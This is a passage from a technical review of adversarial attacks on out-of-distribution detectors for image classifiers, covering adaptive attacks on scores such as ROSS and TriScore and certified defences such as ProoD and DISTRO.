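Five noisy copies of an image are probably too few. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) attacked classifiers that average their predictions over noisy images, using up to 128 copies per step. Using more than 128 brought little further improvement. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so the error with 128 copies is about one-fifth of the error with 5.

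Salman and colleagues' strongest attacks used averaged gradients. They blamed high variance for the weakness of a different method, which estimates the gradient from scores alone. However, Stoica and colleagues cite their work for the claim that averaged gradients vary too much to be useful.

The attack's success also depends on what it averages. Salman and colleagues maximised the loss of the averaged prediction, after an earlier attack that maximised the average of the separate losses proved ineffective. The average loss can rise because the network is very wrong on a few copies, even if it is still right on most. The same could happen with ROSS, since raising the energy score of three copies by 20 raises the average over 25 copies by 2.4 but may not change the median. A better objective would reward the attacker for each additional copy that passes the threshold.

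The other support for the simple attack is Gao and colleagues' finding that averaging is often unnecessary. Without averaging, they succeeded on 96% to 100% of images against five randomised defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaged gradients. But their attack drew new randomness at every step, so it averaged implicitly over the whole run of 200 to 40,000 steps. The attack on ROSS took 40 steps and used no noise.

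Gao and colleagues also found that averaging helps when the noise is strong. At a noise level of 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step reached its target class for 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. The weaker noise in ROSS supports the claim that averaging may not be essential there, but it doesn't justify leaving the noise out of the attack.

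Stoica and colleagues also report that attacks without gradients could not reliably degrade the ROSS score at budgets up to 8/255. That makes a hidden flaw in the gradients somewhat less likely, but searches without gradients are usually weaker than attacks with full access. The 52.7% figure for softmax confidence is therefore an upper limit on how well ROSS detects images under a score-raising attack, and nobody yet knows how far below it the true value lies.

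### Three signals in one score

*TriScore* starts from the idea that one signal is easier to fool than several. Its detector, also called TriScore, combines three signals from the same frozen network. For each signal, a higher value means a less familiar input, which is the opposite of how this report has used softmax confidence and energy so far.

- **Centred energy** subtracts each class's average logit on ID images and then computes the energy score with its sign reversed. This removes the advantage of classes whose logits are always large.
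- **Boundary fragility** measures how easily the predicted class could lose its lead.
- **Transform inconsistency** compares the softmax probabilities for the image with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one.

For boundary fragility, let Δ be the largest logit minus the average of the next four, and let g be the gradient of Δ with respect to the features in a late layer. The fragility is

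−log(Δ² / ‖g‖²)

The ratio Δ/‖g‖ estimates how far the features would have to move for the lead to vanish. A small lead or a steep gradient makes the prediction fragile. TriScore averages this ratio over the original image, its mirror image and the crop.

The detector then puts the three signals on a common scale, in standard deviations from their averages on ID images. It gives more weight to any signal that exceeds a limit typical of ID images. If r_j is the amount by which signal j exceeds its limit, or 0 if it doesn't, the weight is

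weight of signal j = exp(r_j/0.6) / (sum of exp(r_i/0.6) over all three signals)

Suppose the three standardised signals are 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, and only the second, fragility, exceeds its limit, by 2.5. Fragility then gets 97% of the weight, and the combined score is 2.91, compared with 1.10 for a plain average. One high signal is almost enough to reject an image, so an attacker has to keep all three low.

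Fooling all three signals at once is less difficult than it sounds, because they tend to agree. If an attack pushes an image deep into the region of a wrong class, the top logit is high, its lead over the next logit is large, and the prediction may well stay the same when the image is mirrored and cropped. All three signals then indicate a familiar image.

Against ten attacks on the label, TriScore's average AUROC was about 2 to 8 points higher than plain energy's on each of the four ImageNet networks. Its averages ranged from 62.1% to 72.0%, still far from reliable detection. On ordinary OOD images, seven of the 15 other detectors did better than TriScore on average.

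### A detector-aware attack on TriScore

*TriScore* also reports an attack on the complete detector, which many papers on post-hoc scores leave out. The attacker wants the classifier to choose a wrong class and the detector to accept the image. At each of 40 steps, the attack combines two gradients, each scaled to length 1:

direction = gradient of the cross-entropy − λ × gradient of the TriScore

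λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. The exact gradient of the fragility signal would require second derivatives, so the attack treats ‖g‖² as a constant when computing the direction but updates it at every step. The budget was 4/255, and the detector's threshold rejected 5% of clean images. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 images per network that the attack left misclassified and undetected.

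| Network | λ = 0 (label attack) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

With the best λ for each network, the detector-aware attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images, compared with 16% to 77% for the label attack alone. The increase was largest on Swin-T, where TriScore had seemed most robust. At the best settings, the classifier mislabelled at least 99.7% of the images it had originally labelled correctly, so almost all of the attack's remaining failures were images that the detector caught.

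Energy, softmax confidence and three other simpler scores each missed at least 99% of the same images, although the attack did not directly target any of these scores. This is further evidence that one perturbation can defeat many scores computed from the same network. By miss rate, TriScore was slightly harder to fool on some networks, particularly ViT-B/16, but the difference is too small to matter much in practice.

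The attack had to change the label as well as evade the detector. Raising the score of an OOD image is an easier task, because the attack only has to evade the detector. *TriScore* does not test this easier attack, and there is little reason to expect the detector to do better against it.

### Testing a changed score

Each of these methods looked more robust when the attack ignored part of the detector. Earlier classifier defences had a similar problem. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* showed in 2016 that defensive distillation had only hidden the gradient, and two years later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner overcame defences that relied on randomness. *TriScore* shows the same effect within a single detector. Adding the detector's score to the attack's objective raised the success rate on Swin-T from 16.3% to 99.3% with the same budget.

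A single unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of robustness, even if its objective includes the whole detector, because the attack may be poorly tuned. If *TriScore* had tested only λ = 2, it would have reported success rates of 18% to 31%, and the detector-aware attack would have looked weaker than the label attack on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. At that setting, the attack probably put so much weight on evading the detector that it often failed to change the label.

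A more convincing test of ROSS would start from the perturbations found by the attack on the base score and keep the best result at every step, so it could not be weaker than that attack. It would run for hundreds of steps at 8/255, draw about a hundred new noisy copies at each step, and optimize the perturbation to push as many of them as possible past the threshold. If the AUROC stayed near 50%, the case for ROSS would be much stronger.

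*TriScore* suggests randomised or non-differentiable ways of weighting its signals as a future defence, so that the attacker has no clean gradient to follow. Attackers already have methods for approximating the gradient in such cases. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence that randomly drops pixels and then reconstructs the image in a step that has no usable gradient. The attack ran the real defence to compute the output but, when computing the gradient, treated the defence as if it left the image unchanged. A stronger version averaged the gradient over 40 random choices of pixels. The same approach would apply to a detector with a randomised weighting rule, because the attacker needs only an approximate direction.

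## Whether any score computed on a frozen network could resist

Hiding a detector's gradient gives little protection because attackers can usually approximate it. Whether a score computed on a frozen network could be robust at all depends on how far small pixel changes move the network's internal values and on which of those values the score uses.

### Sensitivity matters more than differentiability

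PGD needs a gradient, but a score can be differentiable and still resist it. The average brightness of an image is differentiable everywhere, yet no attack at ε = 8/255 can change it by more than 8/255.

Removing the gradient doesn't make a sensitive score safe either. Rounding the energy score down to a whole number makes its gradient zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can follow the gradient of the unrounded score instead. Every detector already includes a similar step when it turns its score into a decision to accept or reject an input.

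In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) found that networks trained to give low confidence on outliers could have confidence so flat around OOD images that its gradient was exactly zero. They therefore ran several versions of PGD from different starting points and added the gradient-free Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Under these attacks, two adversarially trained detectors, ACET and ATOM, were much weaker than earlier tests had suggested. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, SVHN as the OOD data and ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255), AUROC fell from 99.3% to 4.6% for ACET and from 94.4% to 24.1% for ATOM.

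Differentiable detectors can also be fairly robust. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, trained a network on attacked images and added layers that pull perturbed features back towards a stable point. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this raised detection performance under attack from 37.8% to 80.1%. But the method retrains the network, so the result doesn't show what a score can do when the weights are fixed.

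### When two inputs share the same features

Suppose a score depends on the image only through the features h(x), so that S(x) = g(h(x)) for some function g. Let x be an OOD image and x′ an ID image. If a permitted perturbation δ gives x the same features as x′, then

S(x + δ) = g(h(x + δ)) = g(h(x′)) = S(x′)

If an attacked image has the same features in the frozen network as an in-distribution (ID) image, any deterministic score g computed from those features is the same for both. No threshold can then reject the attacked image and accept the ID one, even if g is discontinuous, secret or itself a large neural network. If g is random, the two scores may differ, but they have the same distribution. The argument covers softmax confidence, energy, ReAct, ASH and any distance measured between these features.

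It does not cover scores that also use earlier layers, where the two images may still differ, or scores such as PRO and ROSS, which run the network on altered copies of the image.

Conversely, a perfectly robust score exists for a given set of images if no permitted perturbations of an ID image and an OOD image produce the same list of features. The score gives 1 to every list that a permitted perturbation of an ID image can produce, and 0 to all others. This does not establish whether anyone could compute such a score, or learn one that works on new images.

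Counting equations suggests that shared features are plausible. A ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image into 512 features. As long as the network is roughly linear, matching given features means solving 512 equations in 3,072 unknowns, a system that normally has infinitely many solutions. The difficulty is finding one that changes no pixel by more than ε. Matching ten logits takes only ten equations, and matching one energy score takes one.

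### How close real networks come

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tried to match features directly. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for the perturbation that minimised

‖h(x + δ) − h(guide)‖²

with no pixel changing by more than 10/255. On Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, they tried 100 random pairs. The network gave the altered image the guide's class in 95 cases and never the source's.

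The altered image's features also moved close to the guide's. Across six networks, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space for 71% to 91% of pairs. In a larger test on Caffenet, only 8% of altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the new features were unusual for their neighbourhood, using a local Gaussian model and the directions to nearby points. In both tests the new features resembled those of natural images, so a distance-based detector that uses this layer would have little basis for flagging the altered images.

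Attacks on the label can also change an image's features. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that most attacked images had features closer to those of real images in the target class than to those of real images in their original class.

These matches were close but not exact, and a close match is enough to defeat any score that varies smoothly with the features. If the score g changes by at most M per unit of feature distance, two images whose features are η apart have scores that differ by at most Mη. To separate them by 4 when η = 0.01, g needs a slope of at least 400. But a score that steep reacts to tiny changes in the features, which gives the attacker another way to move it.

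Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced exact matches, though only in the logits. They built an invertible ImageNet classifier that outputs as many numbers as the image contains. The first 1,000 are the logits, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had the same logits as the first, so it must also have the same softmax confidence, energy and any other score computed from the logits.

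The classifier's error rate of 29.5% was close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18, so the result was not due to a weak classifier. A gradient-based search also found approximate matches in a ResNet-152. However, Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on how much the pixels could change. Their result shows how much visible content the logits discard, but it does not show that a small perturbation can exploit that loss.

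In a synthetic task, a second classifier, trained on the numbers the first one ignored, did not have the same blind spot. A detector that uses more than the logits may therefore have useful information.

Neither experiment settles the question for OOD detection. Sabour and colleagues mostly paired ordinary photographs with each other, and their networks are old. For a more direct test, researchers could perturb SVHN images at 8/255 to match the features of CIFAR-10 images in a current network. They could then train a new discriminator on those features to tell the two groups apart, and attack that discriminator too. If every discriminator failed, that would be strong evidence that the features cannot support a robust score.

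### What a bound on sensitivity would guarantee

Suppose someone could prove that a score never changes by more than L times the largest pixel change:

|S(x + δ) − S(x)| ≤ Lε

If no permitted attack can change a score by more than Lε, then with a threshold t, every OOD image scoring below t − Lε would stay rejected and every ID image scoring at least t + Lε would stay accepted. The CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number that Liu and colleagues compared differ by 4.08 in energy. At ε = 8/255, L would have to be below 65 to guarantee that their scores stay apart if an attacker can change both images, or below 130 if the attacker can change only one.

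Attacks limit how much robustness anyone can prove for a score. If an attack of size at most ε moves the score by c, then L is at least c/ε. A guaranteed AUROC cannot exceed the AUROC under attack. Stoica and colleagues reduced the energy score's AUROC to 3.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so no proof could guarantee a higher AUROC at that perturbation size for the same score, networks and test images.

To be useful, a score needs a sensitivity L that is small compared with the gap between its values for ID and OOD images. Dividing the energy score by 1,000 divides both L and the gap by 1,000, so their ratio stays the same. A score that equals 5 for every image has L = 0 and resists all attacks, but it contains no information.

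*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a related problem, in which a classifier trained too strongly to ignore small pixel changes can also ignore changes that alter what the image shows.

A detector's certified guarantees can hold even when it misses most outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep updating themselves from incoming data, which lets an attacker contaminate what they learn. Its guarantees limit that contamination and the rate of false alarms, and they held at every attack strength. But the attack moved each outlier's features towards those of the nearest ID example, and the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the features moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% when they moved nine-tenths of the way. The guarantees cover neither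 this loss of detection nor pixel perturbations.

### The guarantee for a median over noisy copies

Two images with the same features can have different features once noise is added to both, so the argument about shared features does not rule out scores that average over noisy copies. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proved a robustness guarantee for such scores in systems that locate objects in images, but the guarantee applies to any numerical score averaged this way.

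Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of x, and let q_p(x) be the score that a proportion p of the noisy copies stay below. If the perturbation δ has Euclidean length less than r, then

q_a(x) ≤ q_p(x + δ) ≤ q_b(x)

a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the median, p = 0.5 and b = Φ(r/σ). With r = σ, the median after the attack must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the scores before the attack.

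The proof uses F(x), the proportion of noisy copies of x that score below a fixed threshold. Averaging over the noise makes F change gradually, so moving x by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(F(x)) by at most r/σ. Setting the threshold to q_b(x) gives the upper limit, and the lower limit follows in the same way.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network and doesn't require the score to have an upper limit. The lack of a required limit matters for energy, because a few extremely high scores can move a mean a lot but barely affect a median. The theorem's bound is exact for a linear score, so nobody can improve it without assuming something about the score.

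The theorem measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length, which reaches ε√3,072 on a CIFAR image when every pixel value changes by ε. For ε = 8/255, the length is 1.74, more than 17 times the noise level of 0.1 in ROSS. The table shows the theorem's results at that noise level. The last column gives the number of copies needed for a 95% chance that at least one scores above the upper limit. Estimating the limit requires at least that many copies.

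| Budget | r/σ | Percentile that limits the attacked median | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 1.1 | 86.1 | 21 |
| 1/255 | 2.2 | 98.5 | 200 |
| 2/255 | 4.3 | 99.9993 | about 430,000 |
| 8/255 | 17.4 | 100, to 64 decimal places | about 6 × 10⁶⁷ |

With its 25 copies, ROSS could have a guarantee for changes of about half a brightness step. For changes of eight steps (8/255), the theorem guarantees only that the attacked median will not exceed a score too rare for anyone ever to observe.

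More noise would strengthen the guarantee but ruin the detector. With 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, covering perturbations of 8/255 would take a noise level of about 0.54, and ROSS barely worked on unattacked images at 0.25. On 224 × 224 images, the same perturbation has seven times the Euclidean length it has on 32 × 32 images, so the required noise would also be seven times as large.

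An empty guarantee does not prove that an attack will succeed, because the theorem covers even the worst possible score function and a real network may behave better.

Smoothing can greatly reduce precision even when the ratio of r to σ is modest. Chiang and colleagues smoothed a frozen object detector, YOLOv3, using 2,000 noisy copies of each image. They tested perturbations of length 0.36 with noise of 0.25, a ratio of 1.44. Smoothing reduced the detector's average precision from 48.7% to 32.0% without an attack, and the guaranteed precision was only 4.2%. An actual attack lowered recall by just 1.1%, so they concluded that the guarantee was probably loose. But the attack took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so it may have been weak.

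### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A different argument applies to detectors meant to catch attacks on the label. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every perturbation up to ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr proved that any such classifier can be used to construct one that never refuses and is robust at ε/2 on at least as many images.

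The new classifier first runs the detector on the possibly attacked image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches every image within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

Suppose the attacked image lies within ε/2 of a clean image x on which the detector is robust. The search must succeed, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

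Nobody could run this search on a real neural network, so the theorem does not produce a practical classifier. It also does not prove that robust detection is impossible. Tramèr uses it to test whether claims of robust detection are plausible, because researchers know of no way to make a classifier more robust just by using more computation on each image.

The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector was claimed to handle 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under perturbations of length 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that length. Most of the papers included no tests against attacks designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

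The figures for provable defences fit the theorem closely, and weak attacks cannot inflate them. A certified classifier handled 39% of CIFAR-10 images under perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector handled 37% under perturbations of up to 8/255.

This makes it hard to believe that a post-hoc score could be robust to label attacks. Suppose a score let an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly label or reject 90% of images at 8/255. The search would then give 90% accuracy at 4/255, where the best adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. This robustness would have to come from frozen weights that, without the score, give almost no correct labels under attack. The detector-aware attack on TriScore succeeded, as one would expect if the weights contain no such robustness.

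The theorem does not cover score-raising attacks on OOD images, however, because its definition relies on a correct label, which an OOD image does not have. The definition also counts refusing an attacked ID image as a success, even though score-lowering attacks are meant to cause that refusal.

Robust OOD detection is better described as two-class classification, familiar versus unfamiliar, with no option to refuse. Its difficulty depends on the data. In a greyscale image of a digit, each pixel's red and green values are equal, and an attack at 8/255 can make them differ by at most 16/255, or 0.063. If the average difference between red and green in a colour photograph is 0.13, no attack at this budget can bring it below 0.067. A score that measures this difference would therefore distinguish the two images under any attack at this budget.

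So no general theorem can rule out robust OOD detection. But this score uses the pixels directly, and training a network to recognise animals is unlikely to preserve the same information in a form that resists attack.

### Certifying a second network

Meinke and colleagues took this route with ProoD, which adds a small second network that judges from the pixels whether an image is familiar. If p(i|x) is the probability it gives to "in-distribution", the combined probability of class y is

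p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

where p(y|x, i) is the ordinary classifier's softmax probability. When the second network, called the discriminator, considers an image unfamiliar, the result moves towards 1/K for every class. The classifier's own probability cannot exceed 1, so for every permitted perturbation

confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (highest possible p(i|x + δ))

With ten classes, if no attack can raise the discriminator's output above 0.2, the confidence cannot exceed 0.28, even if the attacker controls the classifier completely.

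Meinke and colleagues used interval bound propagation to limit the discriminator's output. This method starts with the range of values each pixel could take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2u − 3v, with u between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. In a deep network these ranges usually become too wide to be useful. The discriminator therefore has only five layers plus pooling, and its training minimises the upper limit of its output on outlier images.

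Meinke and colleagues trained the classifier after the discriminator, taking the discriminator's output into account, because training the two separately gave weaker guarantees. The bound would also hold for a frozen classifier. The table gives the AUROC (in percent) of softmax confidence under attacks on the OOD images at ε = 0.01.

| ID and OOD data | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
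|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.8 | 0.3 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 81.9 | 0.2 | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 92.3 | 0.5 | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | 92.6 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 67.9 | 67.4 |

The last two columns almost agree, so a better attack could hardly lower ProoD's results. A defence tested only by experiment can't offer that assurance. But the guaranteed values are modest, and on CIFAR-100 they are far below 50%. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the discriminator alone had a higher guaranteed AUROC of 65.6%, but its AUROC without an attack was only 72.6%. ProoD gives up some of the guarantee to keep the classifier's better detection on ordinary images.

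The ordinary network's results are much worse than one would expect from other experiments. In the tests by Stoica and colleagues, the AUROC of softmax confidence was 57.8% at 2/255 and 25.1% at 4/255, and ε = 0.01 lies between these two budgets. Meinke and colleagues used a stronger attack, but they also counted ties as errors, which lowers the AUROC when many confidences round to exactly 1. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) reports 24.5% for the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network at the same budget, but averages over different OOD data that included pure noise. It is therefore uncertain how much a small perturbation lowers the AUROC, though all three results are poor.

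ProoD protects only against attacks that raise the score. It also needs a suitable set of outlier images for training, and its main guarantee covers perturbations up to about a third of the usual 8/255 budget. Meinke and colleagues add that no current method, including theirs, can guarantee a useful FPR95 under attack.

### Removing the noise before scoring

Frozen networks perform poorly on noisy images, which limits how much smoothing they can tolerate. A denoiser can reduce this problem without retraining the network. In the object-detection experiment by Chiang and colleagues, leaving out the denoiser reduced average precision from 32.0% to 9.5% and the guaranteed precision from 4.2% to 0.4%.

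More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images, as denoisers. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a procedure that adds Gaussian noise to an image, scales the result to match the noise level the diffusion model expects, denoises it and passes it to an unchanged vision model. The paper extends the evaluation to tasks other than classification. Franco and colleagues had already applied the idea to OOD detection in DISTRO, which puts one denoising step before ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator.

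They also proved a bound for any classifier smoothed with noise. Let p be the largest class probability after averaging over the noisy copies. If p is above 1/2, then no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can raise it above

p + 0.80 × Φ⁻¹(p)

The limit is 0.80 at p = 0.6, but from about p = 0.66 upward it exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1. The theorem gives no limit when p is 1/2 or less, where a detector would want to reject the image.

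In their experiments, Franco and colleagues gave every image without a certificate a score of 0, so an OOD image with low confidence counted as safely rejected even though an attack might still have raised its score. The certificates also covered perturbations of different sizes for different images. The "guaranteed" AUROC of 89.0% for DISTRO on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a lower limit on its performance at any fixed perturbation size.

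A sharper bound, which Chiang and colleagues take from Salman and colleagues, does cover low confidences. For a probability averaged over noisy copies,

probability after the attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

With p = 0.3, σ = 0.12 and a perturbation of length 0.1, the limit is 0.62. At length 1.74, it is effectively 1.

When Franco and colleagues attacked both systems at ε = 0.01, DISTRO had a higher AUROC than ProoD, at 83.2% versus 64.2% on CIFAR-10 and 62.8% versus 43.8% on CIFAR-100. But the guaranteed AUROC stayed almost the same (59.6% and 59.5% on CIFAR-10) because it comes entirely from the discriminator. Franco and colleagues note that the random noise makes standard attacks much less effective, so some of the 19-point gain on CIFAR-10 may reflect a weaker attack. The guaranteed FPR95 was 100% for both systems, so there is no proof that either would reject any attacked image at the usual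 threshold.
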